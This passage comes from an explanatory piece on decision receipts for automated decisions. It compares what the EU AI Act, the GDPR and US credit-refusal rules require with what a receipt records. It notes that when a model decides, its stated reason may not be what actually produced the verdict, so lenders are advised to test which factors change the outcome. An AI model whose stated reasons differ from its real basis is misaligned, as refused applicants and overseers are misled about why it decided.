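| AI Act explanation (Article 86) | The main elements of a decision made by rules | A plain account of the AI system's role |
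| GDPR explanation | The policy version and the facts relied on | A plain account of how the company used the person's data |
| US credit refusal | Specific reasons, if rules made the decision | The notice itself, and the application in its files |
| A Chenery-style rule, if a company adopts one | The grounds at the time of the decision | Nothing, if the receipt states the grounds in full |

A receipt comes closest to meeting a legal duty on its own when a US lender refuses credit under fixed rules, because the reason code already identifies the factor that decided the outcome. The two EU explanations need more work because their readers are ordinary people. A bank could generate a first draft from the receipt, but "policy version 7" and a digest would mean nothing to the applicant.

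If a model made the decision, the receipt shows the verdict and the model's stated reason, but not whether that reason actually led to the verdict. Both the GDPR and Regulation B require the actual reason. To find it, a lender would need to test which factors change the model's verdict. It should do this before using the model, since a refused applicant may be entitled to reasons within 30 days. A lender that cannot identify the actual reasons should use fixed rules to make the decision.
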